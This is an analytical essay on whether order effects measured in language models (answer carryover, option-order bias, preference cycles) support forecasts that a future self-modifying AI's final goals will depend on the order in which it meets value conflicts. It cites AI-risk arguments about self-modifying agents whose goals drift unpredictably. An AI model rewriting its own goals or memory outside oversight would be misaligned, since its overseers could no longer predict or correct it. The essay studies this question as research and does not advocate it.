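# Limits of in-context order effects as evidence about long-run AI goal consolidation

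## Order effects, value conflicts and goal consolidation

An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by the order of the questions, cases or options. Survey researchers have studied order effects in people for decades, and large language models show them too. Answering one question may change how a model answers the next, but the shift disappears when a new conversation starts. Goal consolidation is a so far hypothetical process in which an agent with conflicting values settles into one stable, consistent set of goals. Some theorists expect this to happen in a future AI that remembers, reflects and changes itself, with the outcome depending on the order in which the AI encounters conflicts among its values. Because order matters in both cases, the order effects already measured in language models might seem to be evidence that goal consolidation will depend on order too.

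### Fixed weights, changing context

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Apart from some random sampling, the model's weights and context determine the next token. The weights are numbers, set by training, that fix how the model responds to any context. The context is the text the model reads when it produces an answer, including its own earlier answers in that conversation. Anthropic's lesson for users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, traces everything such a model knows to one or the other. Chatting with a model adds to its context but does not change its weights. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the context to a working memory and counts the response in progress as part of it, so the end of an answer depends on its beginning.

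The model computes each reply separately, even though the conversation feels continuous to the user. Anthropic's programming guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the programmer sends the full history, including the model's earlier replies, with every request. When the model answers a second question, its input is therefore a single text containing the first question, its own first answer and the new question. The programmer can also replace that first answer with one the model never gave, which is very convenient for experiments.

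A reset starts a new context, which contains nothing from the old one unless someone or something stored it elsewhere. An earlier answer then has no influence, because it is no longer in the text and the weights have not changed. Human forgetting is different, since a memory may fade slowly or linger unnoticed. An earlier answer can still have an effect through persistent state, meaning anything that survives a reset and shapes later behaviour, such as memory files, self-written instructions or changed weights. For instance, Anthropic's coding agent keeps notes to itself from previous sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into each new context, so an old answer can influence later sessions if it gets into those notes.

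### Option order and carryover

The phrase "order effect" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is the effect of the order of the options within a single question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes how it affects people. Those who fill in a questionnaire themselves tend to pick items near the top of a list, while those who hear the list over the telephone more often pick items near the end.

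Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas, printing "yes" first in half of the yes/no forms and "no" first in the other half. The printed order shifted many of the models' verdicts, but not all in the same direction. In the main yes/no test, the Gemini models leaned toward the first option, while every sizeable shift among the Claude models was toward the last. Huang sent each question as a fresh request, so earlier answers could not have caused these shifts. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated three answer options through every position on a test of social bias, and the response switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the items.

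Carryover is an order effect in which an earlier answer shifts a later answer to a different question. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, cites a well-known human example, a Gallup poll from September 1997. Among the half of respondents who rated Bill Clinton before Al Gore, 50% called Clinton honest and trustworthy and 60% said so of Gore. Among the half who rated Gore first, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 68% for Gore. Each man's rating moved toward the other's when he was rated second.

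A simple formula, which Kang analyses as one possible mechanism, shows what carryover could amount to. Suppose that with probability *r* a respondent just repeats the first answer, and otherwise answers the second question as if it stood alone. Write *p*(A) and *p*(B) for the chances of a "yes" to each question when it comes first. The chance of a "yes" to B after A is then

*r* · *p*(A) + (1 − *r*) · *p*(B),

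which differs from *p*(B) by *r* · (*p*(A) − *p*(B)). With *r* at 0.4 the formula gives about 61% for Gore in second place and 57% for Clinton, close to the real poll. It does not hold up as a general account of how people answer, since across many surveys the shifts fail to track the gap between the two questions in the way it predicts. As a picture of carryover, though, it is useful. In these terms, a reset between the two questions sets *r* to zero, and B returns to the answer it would have received alone.

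Reversing two questions changes more than one thing at once, because the second question now follows both a different question and a different answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, separated the two. Each conversation put a question such as "Is chess a sport?" to a model, inserted a one-word answer as if the model had given it, and then asked something else about the same subject, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong ran every pair twice, once with "Yes" inserted and once with "No", and measured

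log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after "No",

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". The two conversations differed in exactly one token, so that token must account for any difference in the second answer. The first answer shifted the second in all 22 models that Armstrong studied, sometimes toward agreement and sometimes away from it, which the repetition formula cannot reproduce. Nothing in the conversations asked the models to be consistent. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) follows similar logic with broader behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy: it holds the later question fixed, varies what the model did just before, and finds that the model tends to do the same again.

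Carryover is closer to goal consolidation than sensitivity to option order is, because it involves one judgment constraining another. Sensitivity to option order shows that a judgment is unsteady, but it involves no earlier judgment. Armstrong's evidence is limited here because most of the questions ask how to classify or describe something, and only some, such as whether most politicians are honest, call for an evaluation. None of them makes a model choose between two things it values.

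### Value conflict and the cost of a cycle

An agent has a value conflict when it cares about two things and cannot choose in favour of both. An editor who values both candour and kindness faces one when a friend hands over a bad manuscript. A single conflict is not a sign of confusion, and the editor may resolve it sensibly. It is a problem, however, if an agent's choices across several cases are not consistent with any ranking.

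Suppose an agent cares about candour, kindness and fairness, and must choose among actions A, B and C. From best to worst, the ranking is A, B, C by candour, B, C, A by kindness, and C, A, B by fairness. The agent compares two actions at a time and prefers the one that ranks higher on more of its values. It prefers A to B because A ranks higher on candour and fairness. It also prefers B to C, based on candour and kindness, and C to A, based on kindness and fairness. Its preferences therefore form a cycle, even though the ranking by each value is consistent.

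No utility function fits these preferences. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number, but here A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The agent can also lose money by acting on its preferences. If it holds A, it will pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and a little more again to swap B for A, leaving it with A and less money. Theorists who expect advanced agents to make their values consistent often cite losses of this kind as the reason.

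An agent would need to record such a repair to make it last. One way is self-modification, in which an agent changes its own instructions, memory, code or weights. The AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued that the direction of such changes could be highly contingent.

### One cycle, three end states

Suppose the agent settles its pairs one at a time. It keeps each preference unless that preference would complete a cycle with those it has already kept, in which case it adopts the reverse. If it starts with A against B, it keeps A over B. Next it keeps B over C. Its preference for C over A would then complete a cycle, so it adopts A over C instead and ends with the ranking A over B over C. Settling the same pairs in a different order can produce a different ranking.

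| Order in which the agent settles the pairs | Preferences it keeps | Preference it rejects | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB, BC, CA | A over B, B over C | C over A | A, B, C |
| BC, CA, AB | B over C, C over A | A over B | B, C, A |
| CA, AB, BC | C over A, A over B | B over C | C, A, B |

The agent always drops the preference that comes up last. The three pairs can come up in six orders, but only the last pair affects the result, so the six orders produce three rankings, with two orders leading to each. These are the same rankings that candour, kindness and fairness gave at the start. The agent therefore starts with three equally weighted values and ends up ranking the actions exactly as one of them does, and the order of the pairs determines which one, rather than anything about the values themselves.

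This is path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the sequence of earlier steps as well as on the starting materials. The agent's end state is the ranking at which it stops, or a set of goals that keeps varying slightly around a settled point.

An agent might avoid this order dependence by looking at all its preferences together before fixing any of them. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the blogger niplav, describes a method along these lines. It represents each preference as an arrow between two options, goes through every possible ranking, and picks the one that requires the fewest additions and deletions of arrows, regardless of the order of encounter. For the cycle above, the method returns a tie. Each of the three rankings in the table requires two edits, deleting one arrow and adding its reverse, and every other ranking requires four. The agent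 still needs something to break the tie, and the order of encounter could do that. Ties were common when niplav generated random preferences over five options, with gaps as well as cycles, and only about one set in twenty had a single nearest ranking.

Some conflicts do have a single best repair, and a step-by-step agent can miss it. In another of niplav's examples, an agent has preferences over four options. It prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, A to C and B to D, all of which fit the ranking A, B, C, D. It also prefers D to A, which does not fit. The smallest repair is to reverse that one preference. But an agent that starts with D over A, A over B and B over C will keep all three, and must then reject both C over D and B over D. It ends with the ranking D, A, B, C, having reversed two preferences when one would have been enough. Here the order dependence comes entirely from committing too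 early, and an agent that surveyed its preferences first would avoid it. A survey does not help in the three-option cycle, because those preferences do not determine a single best repair.

### Reflective equilibrium

Real deliberation is less mechanical than this. It aims at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which an agent's principles and particular judgments fit together and the agent sees no reason to revise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that John Rawls proposed the search for this state as a method for moral philosophy. A person begins with considered judgments, looks for principles that would explain them, and, in light of the relevant arguments, adjusts whichever side seems weaker until the two agree.

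Unlike the A, B, C procedure, reflective equilibrium leaves every earlier step open to revision. An agent that compared C with A last could go back and give up its preference for A over B instead, if reflection turned up a reason to. This might undo some accidents of order, but it does not guarantee a unique result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls allowed for more than one equilibrium even in a single person, and accepted that the starting judgments or the "course of reflection itself" might affect the principles a person settles on. The earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that new elements in a person's thinking may reopen an equilibrium.

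There are respectable reasons, independent of any experiment on language models, to think that a reflective agent's goals could depend on the path it took. It is less clear whether the experiments add to those reasons, because order dependence in one conversation may not tell us that an agent's lasting goals would depend on order too. The agent in the A, B, C example keeps a record of what it has settled and refuses whatever would contradict it. In Armstrong's conversations, an earlier answer matters because it is still in the text, whether or not the model has a policy of standing by it, and a reset removes it.

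## The inference from order effects to long-run goals, premise by premise

Anyone who treats carryover in language models as a sign of how a future AI will consolidate its goals relies on several steps:

1. Earlier answers shift a model's later value judgments.
2. Therefore the model's dispositions do not fix one resolution of its value conflicts.
3. A future agent will also settle its value conflicts in sequence, with earlier settlements constraining later ones.
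4. Whatever makes today's models sensitive to order will still operate in that agent.
5. Therefore the agent's end state will depend on the order in which it meets its conflicts.

Premise 1 reports measurements, while premises 3 and 4 are predictions about a system that does not exist yet. Each "therefore" marks an inference that could fail even if everything before it is true.

### Who argues this way

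The closest published argument to this one is probably an appendix by Kokotajlo (2025) in *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of rapid AI progress. It describes two students who profess the same values but disagree sharply when a philosophy class presents them with strange thought experiments. The same student might have reached different opinions if the framing had been different, or after seeing a different science-fiction film the day before. Kokotajlo concludes that an agent's goals may be stable only in a normal range of circumstances, and that the way the agent extends them outside that range might be "random/path-dependent and hard to predict in advance". The appendix suggests that this is arguably true of most people and language-model agents today, and might be true of some future systems with general human-level abilities. However, it cites no measurements of order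 effects, and it concerns behaviour in unfamiliar situations more than how an agent settles on final goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a conclusion much like premise 5, but they draw on human biography rather than carryover in language models. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they mention people who trace their adult philosophy to a specific thought on a specific day in early childhood. If something had prevented the thought that day, it might never have come back, or might have mattered less. Small differences in the early thoughts of a self-modifying AI could similarly decide which of its preferences win.

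In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) use experiments on language models to draw conclusions about the goals of future ones. They looked for preference cycles, not order effects, in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, to learn whether later models might abandon their goals after examining them. None of these authors states the whole argument, so the five premises are a reconstruction of what a defender would need.

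### Unstable answers and unsettled values

Premise 1 has good support for classification questions but less for choices between values. Even if it is true of both, premise 2 does not automatically follow, because a shift may be too small to matter. For example, a model that answers "Yes" with probability 0.9 after one earlier answer and 0.8 after another usually answers "Yes" in both cases.

A deeper difficulty is that a model's quick verdicts might vary with order even if its values, properly weighed, favour one resolution. Similarly, someone who adds a long column of figures in a hurry may get one total going down and another going up, but the figures have only one sum, and a careful check would find it.

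Premise 2 could mean that the model's immediate answers resolve a conflict differently in different orders, which adds little to premise 1. Or it could mean that the model's values would not favour any one resolution even after full reflection. The conclusion about end states depends mainly on the second, stronger claim, because a reflective agent might correct its hasty mistakes. For example, in the preference cycles discussed earlier, the four-option agent had a single best repair and the three-option agent did not, but an observer who saw only that the final ranking varied with order could not tell which kind of agent it was.

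Lucassen and colleagues' experiment comes closer to the reflective case. They drew sets of six cards from the card game *Dominion*, asked each model which card it preferred in every pair, and searched the answers for cycles. Then they asked whether the model wanted to change its preferences to remove a given cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5, and it chose to remove them every time, under all six wordings of the question. This is some evidence that a more capable model will repair its inconsistencies when someone points them out. But the researchers did not measure which preference the model would reverse, so the result does not show whether the repair would depend on order. *Dominion* also has a fixed aim, winning, which can reveal which choice of card was the mistake, whereas an editor torn between candour and kindness may have no such outside standard.

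### Whether a later agent will settle conflicts in sequence

Any agent with limited time will meet its conflicts in some order. According to premise 3, how it settles the early ones will also constrain how it settles later ones.

The blog post *Value systematization* describes a different route to coherence, in which an agent learns to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, an agent that values keeping promises and telling friends the truth might come to see both as ways of honouring trust. The broader value that fits best could depend on the whole set of old values, regardless of the order in which the agent acquired them. Order might still matter if the agent generalised from the first few values it considered and then interpreted the rest to match.

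An agent could also keep reopening its earlier decisions. Lucassen and colleagues propose the rule that an agent should drop a plan if planning afresh from one of its higher goals, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. They call this a brute-force way to remove path dependence from planning, and they expect more capable agents to come closer to following it. To test the rule, they had models start solving quadratic equations by factoring, which could not work, and interrupted them at intervals to ask whether they should change method. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes just before it changed method, roughly as the rule predicts, while GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern.

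If this trend continues, order may matter less and less to how an agent plans. It is less clear that the same would happen with final values. The rule derives each plan again from the goal above it, but final values have no goal above them. When two final values conflict, an early decision between them may therefore be harder to reverse.

There is some evidence that early choices can persist. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports that choices encouraged by a value statement become embedded in code that later versions of an agent inherit. However, it also reports that self-modification narrowed the performance differences between agents with different values.

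### A shared mechanism or a shared cause

Premise 4 is ambiguous because "whatever makes today's models sensitive to order" could refer to a particular mechanism inside those models or to a more general condition that the mechanism happens to expose.

Armstrong's work gives the best picture so far of a mechanism. In each model, the first answer left a characteristic pattern in the numbers the network computes as it reads, and the pattern was largely the same across topics. Removing it left at most 17% of the effect on the second answer. The rest of the network responded to the pattern much less consistently. Armstrong traced the response to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the smallest models trained to follow instructions, ten heads accounted for the whole effect, but in the largest models the top ten accounted for only 28 to 40%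 of it. In one model, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) reversed the direction of the response.

Since even fairly similar models vary this much, there is little reason to expect the same mechanism in a future agent with different training and perhaps a different design. Developers might also remove the mechanism. Armstrong found a way to suppress most of the effect that barely harmed how well 18 of 19 instruction-trained models predicted ordinary text, though in two models it also changed some answers to questions asked alone.

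Order effects and long-run goals could share a cause even if the mechanism behind the order effects does not survive. For example, an undecided voter might answer a pollster differently depending on the previous question, and later vote for whichever candidate came to the door first. The voter's lack of a firm preference made both the answer and the vote easy to sway, though the questionnaire did not produce the vote. On this view, carryover is a symptom of unsettled preferences in a language model, and a future agent with unsettled preferences could be open to quite different influences, such as the order in which it reflects on its values.

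This is the better ground for the analogy, but it works only if carryover comes from unsettled preferences, and carryover has other possible causes. A model learns from a lot of text in which speakers stay consistent, so it may keep to an earlier answer even on a matter it would otherwise judge firmly. Similarly, a voter with settled views may carelessly tick the first box on a form.

### Three conclusions of different strength

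Premise 5 can support a modest conclusion or a bold one, depending on how much "depend on the order" covers:

- Several end states are possible for the same starting values.
- Order will in fact decide which of them the agent reaches.
- Today's order effects predict which values will win.

Unsettled preferences would directly support only the claim that several end states are possible. Something other than order could determine which one the agent reaches, such as a tie-breaking rule chosen by developers or chance differences in training. The agent might also leave some conflicts unresolved.

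Predicting which goals will win is harder still. A forecaster would need to know the order in which the agent will meet its conflicts, and the order effects observed today would have to keep their direction. A shared mechanism might make that possible, but one whose direction can reverse with the system prompt is not a promising guide. The writers who take path dependence most seriously don't claim to foresee its results either. Kokotajlo calls them hard to predict, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat sensitivity to small changes as one more reason that nobody can forecast an AI's goals.

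### Hesse's and Bartha's standards for an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general form of arguments by analogy. A source resembles a target in known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. Here the source is a language model in a conversation and the target is an agent consolidating its goals.

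The philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements for an argument from analogy. The source and target must share observable properties. Within the source, those properties must be causally related to the further feature being inferred. And the target must not be known to lack any property or causal relation essential to the source. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat by analogy with a fluid. On Hesse's account, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

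The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these requirements as too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared a dozen properties with electricity in the laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Paul Bartha's later account requires a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the known similarities and the further feature. It also requires some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference between source and target.

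Carryover provides good evidence for the connection within the source, since Armstrong changed a single token and the next answer changed. But that connection is between one answer and another, while the argument's conclusion is about end states, which a model that answers two questions never reaches. A defender therefore has to show that a shift between answers is similar enough to a divergence between end states, which is much of what was in dispute.

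The reset looks like a critical difference if the analogy rests on a shared mechanism, because it leaves the mechanism nothing to act on. It matters less if the analogy rests on unsettled preferences, because a model's preferences that were unsettled before the reset are just as unsettled after it.

Meeting Bartha's standard would show only that a hypothesis deserves investigation, not how probable it is. Given unsettled preferences, the hypothesis that several end states are possible seems to meet the standard, but a forecast of which values will prevail does not.

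### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in medicine and social policy. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, reviews Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* with research on language models in mind. Steel observes that people extrapolate from a model system only when they cannot learn enough from the target directly. But to trust the extrapolation, they need to know that the model system and the target are alike in causally relevant ways. If finding that out requires knowing how the target works, they no longer need the model system. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

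His remedy is to compare the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ in important ways. Aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould, cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. To decide which animal was the better guide to humans, researchers compared how all three species break the poison down. Mice were very good at neutralising it at a late stage, while rats and humans were not, so researchers could conclude that the rat was the better model without running the whole experiment on people.

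Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that the aflatoxin case was easier because people had already eaten aflatoxins and already developed liver cancer, and the open question was whether the aflatoxins were responsible. Predicting an effect is harder when neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target. If no one has ever handed out mosquito nets in a region, data from that region cannot show whether residents will hang them over beds or use them for fishing.

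Goal consolidation is a prediction of this harder kind, and the target population does not exist yet. Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the process separately, such as by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes or asking residents what they would do with a net. Researchers can likewise give a present-day agent persistent memory and see whether the goals it settles on early persist. Asking a model which values it would keep is less reliable, because its answer may depend on what came before the question.

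### How far the observation should move a credence

Bayes' theorem gives a way to express how much an observation supports a hypothesis. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a future agent's end state will depend on order, and otherwise expects a unique end state. Suppose also that they would expect to see order effects in today's models with probability 0.95 if the end state is order-dependent, and 0.85 if it is unique. These numbers are only illustrative. After observing order effects, their credence in an order-dependent end state should be

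(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.475 / 0.9 ≈ 0.53.

The observation raises their credence from 50% to about 53%. The change is small because order effects were likely on either hypothesis. A model might repeat itself or favour the first option on a list for reasons unrelated to how a later, more reflective agent would end up. Someone who thought order effects almost always come from deeply unsettled values would choose a lower figure than 0.85. With 0.3, the same observation would raise the credence to 76%, so most of the disagreement about this evidence is about whether 0.85 is the right figure.

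Finding no order effects would have been more informative than finding them. On the original figures, the probability of finding none was 0.05 if the end state is order-dependent and 0.15 if it is unique, so that result would have lowered the credence in order-dependence from 50% to 25%.

Once it is clear that language models are sensitive to order, another finding of order effects should hardly change the credence, because it was nearly certain whichever hypothesis is true. Ten independent findings, each with the original probabilities, would together raise the credence from 50% to about 75%, but actual findings are far from independent. Someone who already knew about order effects when they settled on 50% has taken them into account, so updating on them again would count the same evidence twice.

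## What order effects in language models measure

How much we can learn about a model's values from an order effect depends on what caused the effect, and several experiments from 2026 help distinguish the possible causes.

### What an inserted answer does inside a model

The most controlled evidence on carryover comes from Armstrong, who wrote six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. Pairing the questions in both orders gives 30 pairs per subject and 3,600 in all. Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose computations anyone can inspect, ranging from half a billion to about 72 billion weights. In the main version, Armstrong used the system prompt to tell the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong calls the shift in log-odds defined earlier the coupling.

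Even a large coupling may leave an answer unchanged if the model is nearly certain of it. In about two-thirds of the test pairs for instruction-trained models, the model was at least 99% certain of its second answer when asked that question alone. Switching the first answer moved the probability of "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models. The exception, a model with only 0.6 billion weights, averaged 71 points.

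The pattern that the first answer leaves in a network is a direction. Each layer produces a list of numbers at each token, which work like the coordinates of a point, and changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" moves that point. Each question has its own direction, but the directions share a large part. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more the first answer tended to pull the second the same way. This held for subjects that Armstrong had held out of the analysis until then, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85.

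Removing this shared direction eliminates most of the coupling, while removing a random direction usually makes little difference. But the shared direction seems to do more than record an earlier answer. In two small models, removing it also shifted answers to questions asked alone, by nearly as much as the models' typical confidence in those answers. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to say yes or no.

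The same push along the direction also makes "Yes" more likely for some questions and less likely for others, and training affects which. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. A push toward "Yes" made "Yes" less likely for 14% of questions in Qwen3-4B and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is also the model in which changing the system prompt reversed the effect. The first answer pulled the second in the same direction in 12% of pairs when the model answered as a survey respondent, and in 81% when it answered as a helpful assistant. The ten attention heads that did most to transmit the effect under the survey prompt pushed the opposite way under the assistant prompt. Armstrong made the same comparison in five other models and found no reversal. Still, if the first answer had changed the model's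 opinion of the subject, it would be odd for a new role, with no new argument, to reverse that change.

Under the survey prompt, the model plays a random adult, so it has to guess that adult's views, and the first answer is evidence about them. An adult who has just said that most bankers are dishonest probably doesn't find them trustworthy either. The model could draw that conclusion about anyone without changing its own values.

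The study is also limited as evidence about values because Armstrong imposed the first answers, including some that a model would almost never have given. An answer that a model chose for itself might affect it differently. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then give its "true attitude" to him. The essay shifted that attitude more when the researchers told GPT-4o that it was free to choose a side, but hinted that one would be more useful, than when they assigned it a side.

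The other limit is that few of the questions call for an evaluation, and even those do not test values directly. Someone can change their mind about whether most judges are honest without caring any more or less about honesty.

### Reversing the options in a moral choice

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested models on something closer to a value conflict. They used seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind moral judgment: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. A short description illustrated a violation of each, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a student copying answers in an exam. In each question, five models chose the morally worse of two violations. They repeated this with six sets of descriptions of varying severity, then ran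 every question again with the order of the two situations swapped.

The swap changed the ranking of the principles, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases (five models on six sets each). GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with the same result with and without the swap in three of its six sets.

The swap nearly reversed some rankings. In one set, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the violations, from worst to least bad, as physical care, sanctity, fairness, emotional care, liberty, authority, loyalty. After the swap, its ranking was authority, loyalty, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care. A model that always chose the situation in the same position, whatever the descriptions said, would reverse every choice after a swap, and its ranking would be exactly reversed. The near-reversals therefore look more like position bias than a change of moral view.

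The pull could have this effect because many of the preferences were weak. Wasson and colleagues checked how often a model followed a single ranking with at least 90% probability in every comparison. Only 8 of the 60 sets of choices met this standard, and 6 came from GPT-5.2, the model that the swap affected least. But the researchers had switched off reasoning in all five models, and a model that could reason before answering might have had firmer preferences.

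This is sensitivity to option order, not carryover, because no earlier answer was involved. The models may still have had a stable underlying preference. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, all with physical care first and loyalty last. They regard this as an artefact of averaging, but averaging the two orders might instead cancel the pull toward one position and reveal a real preference. Their average cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it mixes different violations as well as different orders. A cleaner test would average only the two orders within each set.

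### The word "no" and the verdict it expresses

*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's judgment can be stable even when its answers change. The paper is an earlier version of the study of twenty moral dilemmas described above. When a model answers "no" to "Do you approve?", it might be rejecting the action, but it might also be biased towards the word "no" or the last option listed. To separate these explanations, Huang asked about the same action in several ways. Some questions asked whether the model approved and others whether it opposed, which reverses the meaning of "no". Other versions swapped the printed order of the answers or replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels.

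Claude Sonnet seemed to lean toward "no", but a little over half of this lean was toward whichever option came last, and the rest was toward the word "no" itself. The word mattered more in Claude Haiku. GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models showed almost no lean on average. When the options had arbitrary labels, none of the frontier models had a noticeable tendency to reject actions as such.

The models' judgments were much steadier when Huang had them rate the actions on numerical scales instead of choosing a label. The versions of the scale differed in range, wording and which end meant approval. On a common scale from −1 to 1, a frontier model's ratings of the same action typically varied by only 0.12 to 0.21 between versions. For most of the models, the ratings also agreed fairly well with the answers they gave when they could choose freely between the two courses of action. Huang concludes that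 the yes-no bias is not a shift in moral judgment.

The later version includes newer models, and in several of them Huang found a bias toward the affirmative answer, whatever label expressed it. This is still not a moral preference, because it favours approval when the question is "Do you approve?" and opposition when the question is "Do you oppose?" But it means that balancing the words and their order does not remove every bias.

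Huang also shows where these biases matter most, using a simple formula for the probability of a given verdict:

*P* = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*).

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, *m* is the push from the format, and a larger *s* means the verdict responds more gradually to the stance. The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, and the sign depends on which of two equivalent formats the question uses. If *m* and *s* are both 0.2, a model with a neutral stance (θ = 0) gives the verdict with probability 73% in one format and 27% in the other. At θ = 0.8, the probabilities are about 99% and 95%. The push is equally strong in both cases, but it reverses the model's usual answer only when its stance is near neutral.

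An order effect can therefore come from a quirk in how a model answers and still show where the model had no strong preference. The absence of an effect is harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no bias on average, but few of the dilemmas were close calls for it, and according to the formula, its near-zero average came from two opposite pulls that largely cancelled out.

Changing how a model is asked for a verdict can change many of its verdicts, even when the dilemma stays the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models judged 100 unaltered texts under three structured question formats, and 35.2% of the verdicts changed. According to Huang, many such changes could leave the underlying judgment intact. However, Huang sent every question separately, so the experiments do not show whether this also holds for changes caused by carryover from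 earlier questions.

### Reasons given in a different order

Order also matters when models reason and answer at length, so forced choices don't fully explain order effects. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user describes a dilemma to one of four frontier models and asks for advice. The user gives one reason for an action and one against it, either in the same message or in separate ones. Across 48,000 conversations, the researchers varied the order of the two reasons, whether the user stated a view, and whether further considerations came up. Another model scored the final advice from −1, "definitely do not do it", to 1, "definitely do it".

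Reversing the order of the two reasons switched the advice between for and against in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Tennant and colleagues used only one random seed per model, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. But the advice also consistently favored whichever reason came later. This effect was statistically significant in all four models when the reasons came in separate messages, and in none when they came together.

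When the reasons came in separate messages, the model replied to the first before it read the second. The second reason had the advantage, but the first should have had it if carryover simply made the model stand by its reply. So a model does not always stick to its earlier answer, at least when a new argument follows.

The lean may partly be a response to the user. Someone who reads advice and then raises an objection may seem to want a different answer. Tennant and colleagues mention that a user might use the order of reasons to signal this, and three of their four models also shifted toward a view the user stated outright, by 2 to 6.5% of the scale on average. If so, order is not quite as irrelevant as the experiment assumes, because it can indicate what the user wants.

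The study is evidence against the view that order effects come only from yes/no formats. It is weaker evidence of carryover because it reordered the user's reasons, not the model's own answers. Any influence of the model's first reply is therefore mixed with the influence of the reason that prompted it.

### Several rankings in one model

A model might be sensitive to order because it has no single set of preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare items in pairs. One of the four tasks used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a runaway self-driving car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the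 athlete.

A language model that followed a single ranking but made random slips would produce some cycles like this. Chawla and colleagues found more cycles than such slips could explain, and proposed that a language model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. Their statistical model gives each ranking a weight, the probability that the language model will follow it in a given choice. It generally predicted comparisons not used to fit it at least as well as a single ranking did, with some of the largest gains on the Moral Machine dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open-weight models, to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

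If this is right, an earlier answer could affect a later one by changing the weights. Suppose a model follows a ranking that favours candour 60% of the time and one that favours kindness 40% of the time. In some dilemma, it picks the candid option with probability 0.9 under the candour ranking and 0.2 under the kindness ranking, so overall the probability is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

If a kind answer earlier in the conversation swaps the weights, the probability falls to 0.48, and the usual verdict changes even though both rankings stay the same. Carryover would then be a symptom of unsettled preferences, as the argument about long-run goals requires.

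But Chawla and colleagues did not vary earlier answers, so we can't tell from their data whether the weights shift this way. To check whether presentation order explained the cycles, they repeated the analysis with the wording and order of options fixed, and the cycles remained. Several rankings may therefore explain the cycles without explaining order effects.

Models also showed several rankings in a task that didn't involve values. When they compared the populations of American cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it followed most. Cities have only one correct order by population, so the model was confused about a fact. Chawla and colleagues interpret the rankings in moral tasks as different systems of value, but some of them could be confusion too. They claim only that models behave as if they held several rankings, not that such rankings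 exist inside the network.

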